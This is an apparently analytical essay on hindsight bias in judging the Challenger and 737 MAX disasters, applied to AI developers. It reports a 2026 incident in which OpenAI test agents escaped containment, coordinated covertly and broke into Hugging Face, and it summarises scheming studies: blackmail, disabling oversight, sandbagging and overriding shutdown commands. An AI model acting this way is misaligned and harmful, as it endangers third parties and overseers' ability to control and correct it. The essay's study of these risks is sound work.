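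No one could have known that Challenger's joint would fail on 28 January, but launching in that cold was unreasonable given the doubts about the joint and how little harm a delay would have done. Likewise, no one at Boeing is known to have predicted the Lion Air crash, but it was unreasonable to make MCAS four times as powerful without repeating the analysis of what would happen if it failed.

### Who gets to say what went wrong

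Some sociologists object to cultural explanations because such explanations hide managers' power over other people. Susan Silbey (2009) criticised the fashion for blaming disasters on a poor "safety culture", arguing that invoking culture "obscures the different interests and power relations" in organisations and often shifts attention to low-level workers. She counted Vaughan among the sceptics of this fashion, but her objection still applies to any account in which "the culture" accepted a risk, because only some members of that culture could stop a launch, and the rest had to ask them to.

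The sociologist Charles Perrow accepts the appeal to hindsight for operators but is much less forgiving of those in charge. His *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, describes systems so complex and fast-moving that small failures combine in ways operators cannot understand at the time. He writes that saying an operator should have done something else "is possible only after the fact". In a passage quoted in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013), Perrow says that investigations usually begin by assuming that the operator failed. He says blaming the design would mean expensive refits, and blaming management would threaten the people who run the system.

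Allinson notes that Perrow did not consider Challenger a "normal accident." Perrow's argument is a much stronger defense of the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews than of managers who had years to study a known problem.

Dekker and the anthropologist James Nyce take the suspicion of official blame further, writing that "Cause is a political construct, and scapegoating a play of power." In one of their examples, Boeing's representatives insisted that the pilots in two earlier 737 crashes had pressed the wrong rudder pedal, but the fault turned out to be in the rudder's control units, which were very expensive to fix. In another, a court convicted a nurse of manslaughter over a fatal medication error. A doctor's ambiguous, unsigned order, which might have helped her defence, had disappeared within days of the death.

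Critics think this approach excuses individuals too readily. Dekker and Nyce cite the psychologist James Reason for the objection that tracing accidents back to national budgets or economic systems dilutes accountability. They also discuss Feldman's 2004 analysis of the shuttle accidents. Feldman argued that engineers have a special duty to prevent harm because they understand dangers that others do not. He wanted professional societies to enforce this duty, if necessary by taking away an engineer's licence.

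Dekker and Nyce answer that telling junior people to speak up leaves their superiors' power unchanged. A trainee surgeon may have permission to question a senior surgeon but still needs that surgeon's letter of recommendation. This is a good reply for Challenger, where engineers did speak up and managers overruled them. It works less well for MCAS, because the engineers who discussed repeated activation in 2016 did not press for a redesign, and a stronger sense of professional duty might have helped.

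The claim that cause is a political construct is too sweeping, since the rudder example is persuasive only because the rudder really was faulty. A more useful lesson is to ask who benefits from an explanation, whether it assigns blame or says the risk was clear only in hindsight. A company that tells investigators nobody could have known is also trying to control the account of what went wrong, and outsiders should check its claim against the record.

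### Safe outcomes mislead too

Knowing the outcome can also make people too lenient. A risky decision that ends well tends to look sound, and before a disaster people may have seen only safe outcomes.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups gave the manager credit for luck, rating him or her about as highly after a near miss as after a success. Both of these ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

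Further experiments examined what people do after learning of a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley published screenshots of one of them with the paper. Participants entered decisions for each day of a simulated operation, using estimates of possible wheel damage, and students received payoffs. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses.

People who knew about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate might have been reasonable learning from experience, but feeling safer at the same odds is not.

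How people describe a near miss seems to affect how much danger they see in it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018 is easy to see that way because it landed safely, but it might have crashed without the off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

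Safe outcomes do carry some information, and a calculation with invented odds shows roughly how much. Before Challenger, seven shuttle flights had returned with damage to a field joint. Suppose a manager had started out thinking it equally likely that such damage would destroy the shuttle one time in ten or one time in a thousand. After seven safe returns, the probability that the higher risk is the true one should be

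0.9⁷ ÷ (0.9⁷ + 0.999⁷) ≈ 33%.

The manager's estimate of the risk on the next damaged flight should therefore fall from about 5% to about 3%, which is still high enough to worry about. The calculation also leaves out the fact that damage kept occurring, which was a bad sign.

Tinsley has since written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a claim about what comes before disasters, so we cannot infer from it how often a near miss leads to one.

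Dillon and Tinsley suggest holding managers accountable for near misses, which would also make blame fairer. Marshall's decision to keep flying after an O-ring burned on flight 51-B was already open to criticism in July 1985, before anyone had died. A critic who would have faulted the decision then, and would still fault it if Challenger had landed safely, is not relying on the outcome.

### Five tests for a plea of hindsight

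Five questions help to separate a fair plea of hindsight from an excuse. Records made before an accident can answer each of them.

One test is whether anyone objected at the time. An objection counts for more if it names a specific failure and asks for a specific action, because some people object to everything. Thiokol's charts recommending against the launch did both. Boeing's emails from before the Lion Air crash contain questions and one brief reservation but no request to hold back the aircraft, so by this test the appeal to hindsight is fairer for Boeing. But silence is weak evidence of safety, as Ben Powers's account of giving up the argument at Marshall suggests.

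**Did people skip an easy check?** It is fair to criticise an organisation for this if its own evidence had pointed to that check over the many others it could have run. By that standard, both Thiokol and Boeing did badly. Thiokol had warned in February 1985 that cold made leaks more likely, but nobody worked out the O-ring temperatures of past flights. Boeing had seen one of its test pilots take more than ten seconds to respond, but there is no sign that it tested the failure on a larger group of ordinary airline pilots.

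**Did they loosen a standard after something breached it?** Engineers can properly revise a limit when they learn more about how a part behaves, but a revision is harder to defend if it rests mainly on the vehicle having returned safely. NASA dropped its requirement for a backup seal in 1983 when tests showed that the joint did not meet it, and it kept flying in 1985 after erosion went far beyond the predicted maximum. Boeing's case is less clear because it did not formally relax a limit. However, it kept its assumption about pilots' reaction times after a test cast doubt on it, and it continued to rely on an old safety analysis after making MCAS much stronger.

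The defence that others agreed with a decision is weaker if they lacked important facts. NASA headquarters approved shuttle flights after a review that no longer mentioned the effect of temperature on the O-rings. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had redesigned it. Neither approval is independent evidence that the risk looked acceptable, even if the omissions were innocent.

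Allinson's best argument is that the engineers' failure to show Challenger was certain to fail was no reason to launch, because no engineer could have shown that. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the status quo, by which he means the shuttle standing on the pad. He quotes Vaughan's answer that the burden shifted because Thiokol had departed from its earlier position. For her, the status quo was a launch that NASA had approved two weeks before. Each side can define the status quo to suit itself, so appealing to it cannot settle who had the burden of proof.

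NASA's own rules are a better guide. Vaughan summarises them as prohibiting a launch unless tests verified that the shuttle met all the launch criteria, and as requiring consensus. Robert Lund of Thiokol admitted that his group had tried to prove that the motor would fail, which reversed its usual task. We can recognise this as a departure from normal practice without knowing about the accident.

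Comparing the harm from each possible mistake supports the same conclusion. If losing a crew is a thousand times as bad as a day's delay, NASA should wait whenever a day's delay would reduce the chance of losing the crew by more than 0.1 percentage points. Requiring proof that the launch would fail before agreeing to wait raises that threshold to nearly 100 percentage points.

In the MCAS case, Boeing formally had the burden of showing that the aircraft was safe. For a false sensor reading, it relied on "Engineering judgment" when it needed an analysis. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA and Boeing kept the aircraft in service because they assumed pilots would respond correctly, although the crash had just given them a strong reason to test that assumption.

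## How clear are the signs of misalignment that AI developers see?

NASA's engineers disagreed about what a burned O-ring meant for the next flight, but nobody doubted that the ring had burned. AI developers often disagree even about what they have observed. When a model does something alarming in a test, they can read every word it produced and still dispute whether it was pursuing its own aim or playing along with an artificial scene.

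### Findings that fit two explanations

One well-known finding comes from a 2025 test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a fictional workplace, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair with a colleague, and it blackmailed the employee. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes the test.

The alarming reading is that the model chose a harmful plan nobody had asked for. A more deflationary reading is that the researchers wrote a scene that contained the means of blackmail, and the model continued the story as a human author might have. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including accounts of how people deceive others and gain power. This second reading is only partly reassuring, because if a company gave a model access to real email, a model that copied a blackmailer could do as much harm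 as one with a blackmailer's motives.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident the month before, in which models it was testing had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reviewed how it had trained the main model involved. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. During one training run, the model's agents (copies of it that act through software tools) increasingly probed parts of their computer environment that were off limits. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

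This could mean that training was teaching the model to ignore limits, and OpenAI did find cases in which training rewarded such behaviour. But OpenAI also wants models that find efficient solutions, and it writes that shortcuts "can even be the desired behavior", so it is hard to separate cheating from initiative during training. Most of the cheating it found was mundane, such as looking up an answer on a public website. Probing was especially common when the tools a task needed were missing or broken. This explains why a model would probe at all, but not why it did so more often as training went on, unless the share of such tasks was also rising.

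OpenAI made these measurements after the break-in, so nobody there was looking at those curves in June. It used monitors that it had improved at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved, but that doesn't make the rise an illusion, provided it used the same monitors for the whole run.

After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often its models would compromise computer systems outside their task. In early experiments, adding the instructions and software from its public products cut the rate by a factor of more than a hundred. This is good news for ChatGPT's users because it suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the bare conditions of a research test. It is less reassuring about the model itself, which was the same in both conditions. If one run in ten went wrong without the additions, about a thousand in every million would still go wrong with them.

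### The lesson from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers took moments like this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist, hoped for the same from his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded every session and studied the videos. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In one of his most famous "sentences", Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange.

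In their view, research on scheming has similar faults. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks comparison conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and is too quick to describe what models "understand" or intend. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. The models then came across information suggesting that their developers wanted something different. Some were willing to take unethical steps, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, to achieve their goal. They may have been scheming, or simply following the instruction. Running the same scenario without that instruction would help to tell which.

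A researcher who publishes the most alarming transcript out of thousands is also much like an accident investigator who opens only the file on the part that failed. Readers can't tell how unusual the transcript is without knowing about the others.

The criticism fits some of the experiments better than others. One experiment that Summerfield and colleagues review made a proper comparison, and the model did worse on mathematics questions when it had read that a high score would prevent its deployment than when it had not. In another experiment, models sometimes overrode a shutdown command even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to, so obedience is a poor explanation for their behavior.

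Researchers who run such tests also have a good reply to the complaint about anecdotes. One clear case shows that a model can do something, and a developer needs to know this before anyone has measured how often it happens. Summerfield and colleagues would probably accept that, since they say the risks should be taken seriously and ask for stronger evidence. The two sides disagree mostly about how much one can infer about a model's aims from a single case.

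The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has recorded 44 incidents involving the leading AI companies' agents. Some agents went against what their users wanted, while others escaped from a test or made up results. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without the total number of runs. But they do not appear to come from scenarios written to tempt a model, so it is harder to attribute the agents' behaviour to a contrived setup.

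The argument continued even after a real break-in. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His suspicion is reasonable, because a company that reports a dangerous model also advertises a powerful one. But it does not cast doubt on the breach, which Hugging Face had found and announced before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

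### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Its technical report gives this sequence of what staff saw and did in 2026.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what this meant |
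| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
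| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the test the same day |
| 20 July | Investigators at OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the breach | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) therefore counts about a week in which OpenAI did not know what its models had done (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

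The advice of 27 June is understandable. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce something like hacking, so responders who had traced the alert to such a test may have felt that they had explained it. But the test explained only where the activity came from. They had also found that the agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and to move through OpenAI's network, neither of which was part of the test. On-call staff could have recognised that as a reason to pause without knowing about Hugging Face.

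OpenAI's response on 19 July supports this criticism. The same tool raised an alert, responders again traced it to the hacking test, and this time they began shutting the test down about five and a half hours later. Nobody connected the activity to Hugging Face until the next day. The comparison isn't perfect, because by then the agents had gone much further into OpenAI's systems and staff had the experience of 5 July. Still, it shows that OpenAI's responders could decide to stop the test because of activity inside the company, with no known victim outside it.

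Staff took the service offline on 5 July, the day they found the compromise, and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. This was a good way to repair a security hole. But the agents had found a flaw that the maker did not know about, and OpenAI was about to restart a test that rewarded them for finding flaws. Fixing one flaw gave little assurance that they would not find another. They did find another, but relying on the fix was already weak reasoning on 7 July, before that happened.

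OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Its responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before OpenAI began planning the restart around the July repairs. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew that agents meant to work alone were sharing what they learned, but those in charge of the repair did not.

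OpenAI also had automatic monitors that might have helped. It already used them to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

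That estimate has the same problem as Tufte's chart of O-ring damage, because people who know what went wrong also know what to look for. OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors for the review. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate overstates what OpenAI could have caught in July. The decision to leave the tests unmonitored is still open to criticism, because the tests combined capable models with reduced safeguards and OpenAI had already judged monitoring worthwhile for ordinary coding work.

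### The employees' emails

At least two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. In the article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI has since said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

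The reporters saw the emails, so this evidence does not depend on anyone's memory. The emails also describe a specific gap, which OpenAI later agreed mattered. In those respects they are better evidence than most warnings that surface after a disaster. But the reporters went looking for such messages after the break-in, and outsiders can't tell how many other concerns the same executives heard that spring.

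Marcus's title claims more than the emails support. The employees warned that nobody was watching the tests properly, not that models would attack another company. Thiokol's engineers, by comparison, warned about a specific joint, in cold weather, before a specific launch. The executives' answer is more damaging than the warnings because, as the Times describes it, they did not dispute the gap in monitoring and said that the schedule came first.

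A second set of warnings is less relevant than it sounds because it was about protecting OpenAI's technology from outsiders, including foreign governments. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Lax habits may have weakened both this protection and the containment of models, but they are different tasks. Several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised when OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room in October. People often say they were not surprised after an event, but these employees had complained beforehand.

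### "Could have", "should have" and "saw"

OpenAI writes in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post it published the same day, OpenAI uses almost the same sentence but writes that the signals "should have triggered" one.

"Should have" admits a fault, whereas "could have" admits only that another course was possible, which is true of nearly every accident. Admitting a fault is hard to reconcile with the reference to hindsight. If staff needed to know about the break-in to see that the signals called for action, they did nothing wrong by not acting. If what they knew at the time was enough to show that the signals called for action, the judgment doesn't depend on hindsight. OpenAI says it had weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to "early warning signs of misalignment", which suggests that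 the second case is at least partly true.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* puts the stronger version in its headline. The article's facts are accurate, and OpenAI also used the phrase "warning signs". But "OpenAI saw" treats a team in May, on-call staff in June and leaders in July as one observer who had watched the whole sequence. The article's opening sentence says instead that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the signs. Some people at OpenAI missed signs, while others saw them and didn't act.

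Other coverage gives the opposite impression. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* includes a Washington Post report that staff "didn't notice for weeks" what their systems had begun doing in the spring. This is compatible with the Axios headline, because the first message between agents dates from 12 May and the team noticed the activity about two weeks later, well before the break-in.

OpenAI's record of events has a gap that favours the company. The table at the end of its technical report lists dozens of key events, including the incident that responders opened on 5 July and the alert of 19 July. It omits the team's observation in late May and the alert of 27 June, which appear only in the main text. The reason may be innocent, since the table is mostly a log of what the agents did. But someone who relied on the table would think that staff first noticed a problem in July. Scattering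 warnings like this makes them look fainter, which is the opposite effect of the cherry-picking that Dekker criticises.

### In which sense did OpenAI know?

By 27 June at the latest, a tool had flagged agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's own systems, responders had traced the behaviour, and staff had recorded it. No published document from before the break-in describes a danger to another company.

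There is also no evidence that anyone expected such an attack. One of the outside researchers who later investigated it wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A specialist's surprise is some evidence that the attack was hard to predict, because hindsight bias usually makes past events seem more predictable than they were. This surprise doesn't entirely excuse OpenAI's staff, who had information in June that outsiders lacked.

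The people making decisions were better informed on some dates than on others. On 27 June, the responders knew about the message board and the movement through the network, and on-call staff based their advice on this. In early July, the leaders handling the incident knew about the compromised service but not about the board. OpenAI has not identified who approved the restart, so it is unclear how much that person knew.

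A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can be lost when knowledge is split in this way. Suppose that the chance of a serious breakout is 1% to begin with, and that each of three signs is five times as likely if a breakout is coming as if it is not. A team that sees one sign should raise its estimate to about 5%. Someone who sees all three should raise it to

(0.01 × 5³) ÷ (0.01 × 5³ + 0.99) ≈ 56%.

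The true figure would be lower, because the calculation treats the signs as independent when they all came from the same habits in the same models. Still, three teams could each reasonably judge a breakout unlikely while the company as a whole had enough evidence to be alarmed. This shifts some of the blame from the individual decisions to the arrangements for sharing information.

The on-call staff evidently thought the activity was tolerable, and the leaders took the July compromise seriously as a security breach. According to OpenAI, its wider implications for containing and aligning the models "were not yet understood". This account comes from the company under criticism, just as the account of the Marshall managers' confidence came from the managers themselves. But the restart is consistent with it, because a company that expected its models to attack someone probably would not have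 restarted them two days after finding them in control of one of its servers.

The case that staff should have recognised the danger grows stronger with each date. In late May they had seen a rule broken during training, with no sign of damage. It was reasonable to expect them to report it, but not to stop all work. By 27 June the agents were moving through a network they were not supposed to be in, and a pause would have done little harm because OpenAI could run the test again. By 7 July OpenAI knew that its models had taken over a service it relied on to contain them. That was enough to conclude that the models might get past its controls again, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI should have established how the agents had cooperated before letting them resume.

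### How far the O-ring comparison holds

The resemblance to Challenger is closest in early July. Engineers found damage, fixed the cause they identified and resumed, much as Marshall and Thiokol raised the leak-test pressure in 1985 after the first O-ring on flight 51-B failed to seal. In both cases, the repair addressed one cause but left open whether the same failure could happen another way. The executives' reply about release dates would also have seemed normal at NASA. OpenAI's leaders knew less than its responders did, an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

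Marshall's engineers had more than eight years between the first pressure test that worried them and the loss of Challenger. At OpenAI, about six and a half weeks separated the late-May observation from the start of the break-in, two weeks separated it from the June alert, and only four days from the restart. The normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA took years of repeated flights, and there was hardly time for anything similar between May and July. It seems more likely that OpenAI's staff had not yet worked out what they were looking at than that they had grown used to a known danger.

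The comparison fits cheating in general somewhat better. For about a decade, OpenAI has studied models that earn rewards in unintended ways. It calls this a common problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. People can easily stop worrying about a sign of trouble that turns up constantly and that someone usually fixes. That might have made the agents' conduct in May and June seem routine, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that it did.

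Another difference from the O-ring is that a capable model with a task it cannot complete may do something close to searching for a new way to fail after engineers fix the first. A successful repair is therefore weaker evidence of safety for OpenAI than it was for NASA. But the stakes that OpenAI's staff could see were lower, because they believed the agents were running in a closed environment, whereas NASA was launching seven people. Thiokol's engineers also argued against the Challenger launch, while nobody is known to have argued against the restart on 7 July.

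OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. That is doubtful as a description of the risk, because models getting out of tests was not rare, even if this combination of events may have been. Axios reports that within weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### What investigators have added

The independent investigation published so far does not establish what staff knew. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, covers what the models did, mostly from 7 July onwards. It does not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation process, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore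 the only source for the May observation and the June advice, although a company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it.

Politicians began asking about those decisions in September. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to keep testing after detecting the behaviour. His charge would apply equally if the models had never reached Hugging Face. But it is too broad if he means that the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July detected the same thing. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands for information from members of both parties.

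State authorities can compel answers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served one, a year after approving the company's for-profit restructuring. None of these inquiries is known to have published findings by early December 2026. The documents investigators could obtain include whatever the team wrote in late May, any record of the on-call staff's reasons on 27 June, and the messages in which someone agreed to restart the tests.

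## How can AI developers be judged without relying on hindsight?

Officials began investigating OpenAI after its models had broken into Hugging Face, so they already know which of the company's alerts mattered. Judging a developer without hindsight requires records made, or opinions given, before anyone knew the outcome.

### Drift or learning?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) tries to make such a judgement now. It argues that the leading AI companies show the same four conditions that preceded the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Competition makes safety work look like a delay. Each release that passes without disaster makes the next one seem safer. Safety findings do not always reach the people who decide on releases. And the companies write, apply and enforce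 their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the FAA's certification work.

The self-written policies are the easiest of these to confirm, because companies publish them. The evidence for competitive pressure is thinner. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that people urging caution now carry the burden of proof, but three of them appeared between 2014 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. They also write that "Boeing's engineers knew the risks", which overstates the record, since those engineers had judged repeated MCAS activation to be minor.

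All three of their historical cases ended in disaster. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift leads to failure. They also cite a review by Sedlar and colleagues (2023) of 33 studies, which found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. If nearly every organisation that manages danger has these dynamics, finding them at an AI company is little help in predicting whether it will have a disaster.

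Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence for drift exists only after the failure it is supposed to predict. Resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies fit drift, but they also fit a company that is learning. They propose telling the two apart by checking what happened before each policy change. A company that is learning should revise its rules after new safety information, such as an incident or a test result, while one that is drifting should revise them after competitors' moves, with wording that becomes more permissive over time.

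This test would require three dated lists: one of every version of each company's safety policies, one of competitors' releases and other commercial events, and one of safety findings and incidents. Readers would also have to mark each policy change as stricter or looser. They should do this soon, or at least without knowing what happened later, since a disaster would make earlier changes look more reckless.

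The results could still mislead. AI companies release models so often that most policy changes will come soon after a rival's release. If rivals' releases came at random, three weeks apart on average, about 76% of a company's policy changes would fall within 30 days after one, even if the company ignored its rivals. Researchers would have to compare the real share with that baseline. Some events also belong on two lists, because a rival's new model is a commercial threat and may also reveal a new danger. And a company can loosen a rule because it has learned something, for example that a required test doesn't measure anything useful.

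A company can also drift without changing its written policy. Boeing did not formally relax a limit when it made MCAS stronger, and Barkett and colleagues themselves argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift. Finding no loosened rules would therefore be weak reassurance. Finding several rules that were each loosened just after a rival's launch, and none after a safety finding, would be much better evidence of drift, and it would be available before any accident.

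### What to write down before a release

The simplest record is a dated probability estimate. Before a release, the people responsible each write down how likely they think a defined harm is within a defined period, and someone outside the team stores the estimates. Reviewers then don't have to rely on people's memories, which tend to shift towards the outcome. The estimates show what people believed, but not whether they had good reason to believe it. NASA's managers, for example, put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 with little evidence. An estimate is therefore much more useful if people record their reasoning with it.

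Thresholds set in advance record what the developer itself considered a reason to stop. Challenger provides the best evidence of their value. Engineers had written down their erosion limit before the damage on flight 51-B exceeded it, so a critic can fault the decision to keep flying without mentioning the accident. But the limit didn't stop the launches, because Lawrence Mulloy kept waiving the launch constraint.

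A rule for changing thresholds might have helped. It could allow a looser threshold only for the next model, never for the one that has just crossed the old line, and require approval from someone with no stake in the release date. Barkett and colleagues go further and want each stage of a release to require positive evidence of safety, not just a lack of bad news. They report no trial of this. Even a threshold that everyone respects can measure the wrong thing, as Thiokol's erosion limit did.

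Barkett and colleagues also want companies to document safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to release. A written answer shows who received the warning and why they rejected it. Glenn Eudy's reasons are hard to reconstruct because the Rogers Commission found no reply from him to the memos about the booster joint. OpenAI's executives left a record of their reasons when they replied to the employees who warned about monitoring.

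A written answer can still be wrong, as was the written reply at Boeing that MCAS would shut down immediately. The procedure would work better if whoever answers had to say what they checked. Some people will also abuse it, since staff can file objections to protect themselves and managers can reply with stock phrases.

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its product has already failed badly and writes down how that happened. Barkett and colleagues recommend pre-mortems because the exercise makes people state risks they were tacitly accepting, but they give no results from AI companies. The experiments on hindsight bias offer some indirect support, because writing down reasons for other outcomes reduced the bias. However, those experiments studied how people judge the past, not how to prevent accidents.

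Pre-mortems can also mislead later readers. If a team lists forty ways to fail and one of them happens, that entry will look like a prediction. The team should give each entry a rough probability and record what it did in response, and an investigator should read all forty entries.

### One forecast and fifty

Suppose a developer records a 2% chance that a new model will contribute to serious harm within a year, releases it, and harm follows. The estimate may have been right, because an event with a 2% chance happens one time in fifty. The harm is still some evidence that the estimate was too low, because harm would have been ten times as likely if the true risk was 20%.

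How far to revise depends on how much one trusted the developer beforehand. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that the true risk was 20%, and otherwise accepted the figure of 2%, should now put the chance that the risk was 20% at

(0.1 × 0.20) ÷ (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 53%.

Someone who started at 1% should move only to about 9%. So two reasonable people can look at the same accident and disagree about whether the developer was too optimistic. To settle the disagreement, they would have to examine the tests and reasoning behind the estimate.

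An accurate 2% risk estimate would not by itself justify the release. Suppose the harm would cost $5 billion, and a two-month delay for more testing would have cost $20 million and cut the risk to 1%. The delay would have reduced the expected cost of harm by $50 million, more than the delay would have cost. By the Learned Hand standard, the developer should have waited, whether or not harm followed.

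Fifty forecasts are enough to begin to judge a forecaster. If a developer estimates a 2% risk of harm for each of fifty separate releases, and that estimate is correct every time, an average of one release will be harmful. The table compares this with the results when the developer still estimates 2% but the true risk is 4% or 10%.

| Harmful releases out of fifty | Probability if the true risk is 2% | If it is 4% | If it is 10% |
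|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 13% | 0.5% |
| One | 37% | 27% | 3% |
| Two | 19% | 28% | 8% |
| Three | 6% | 18% | 14% |
| Four or more | 2% | 14% | 75% |

Four or more harmful releases would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. But a developer whose true risk was double its estimate would usually go unnoticed, because it would reach four only 14% of the time. A perfect record would not prove that the risk was low, since even at a true risk of 5% per release, fifty releases would all pass without harm about 8% of the time.

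These figures assume that the releases are independent, but real releases are not. Models from one company share training methods, so a single mistaken assumption could make all fifty forecasts too low. A developer could also forecast 2% for every release and match the overall rate without being able to tell a risky release from a safe one.

It would be better to test a developer's forecasting on small, frequent events than to wait for several disasters. For example, the developer could forecast whether a model will reach the internet from a closed test in the next month, and it could collect fifty forecasts of this kind within a year. Poor results would be a good reason to distrust its 2% estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, though good results would not prove that it can estimate that risk.

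### Judging a decision after the fact

When nobody recorded an estimate beforehand, investigators can still try to get a foresight judgement by giving outside specialists the file as it stood on the day of the decision, leaving out what happened next, and asking what they would have done. This could reduce hindsight bias considerably, since students in the Duluth experiment who knew about the flood were more than twice as likely to fault the city as those who didn't.

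Specialists will recognise a famous accident, so this method is better suited to minor incidents that few outsiders have heard of. Investigators could remove the names and mix the file with others from projects that ended safely, so that reviewers can't assume a disaster. Knowledge of the outcome may still influence which documents are included, unless investigators follow a fixed rule, such as including everything that reached the decision-maker in the previous month. The method works best when a second team reviews the file before the release, because there is no outcome to hide yet.

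To compare a warning with similar ones that were not followed by harm, investigators need records of those warnings, which some industries keep. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) report in *Robot Accident Investigation* that England's National Health Service records over two million safety incidents a year, of which around 50,000, or about one in forty, cause moderate or severe harm or death. An investigator who finds that an alarming report preceded a patient's death can therefore compare it with many others. Airlines and hospitals also investigate their own near misses, often within days or weeks.

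*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Developers have logs of automated alerts, but these would be an incomplete substitute. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited in that paper, found that people, not monitors, reported 38% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

Sometimes no accident follows a warning because someone acted on it. An investigator who counts such warnings as false alarms will underrate the warning that people ignored. The archive is useful for this purpose only if staff also record how they responded to each warning.

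### When a warning becomes evidence

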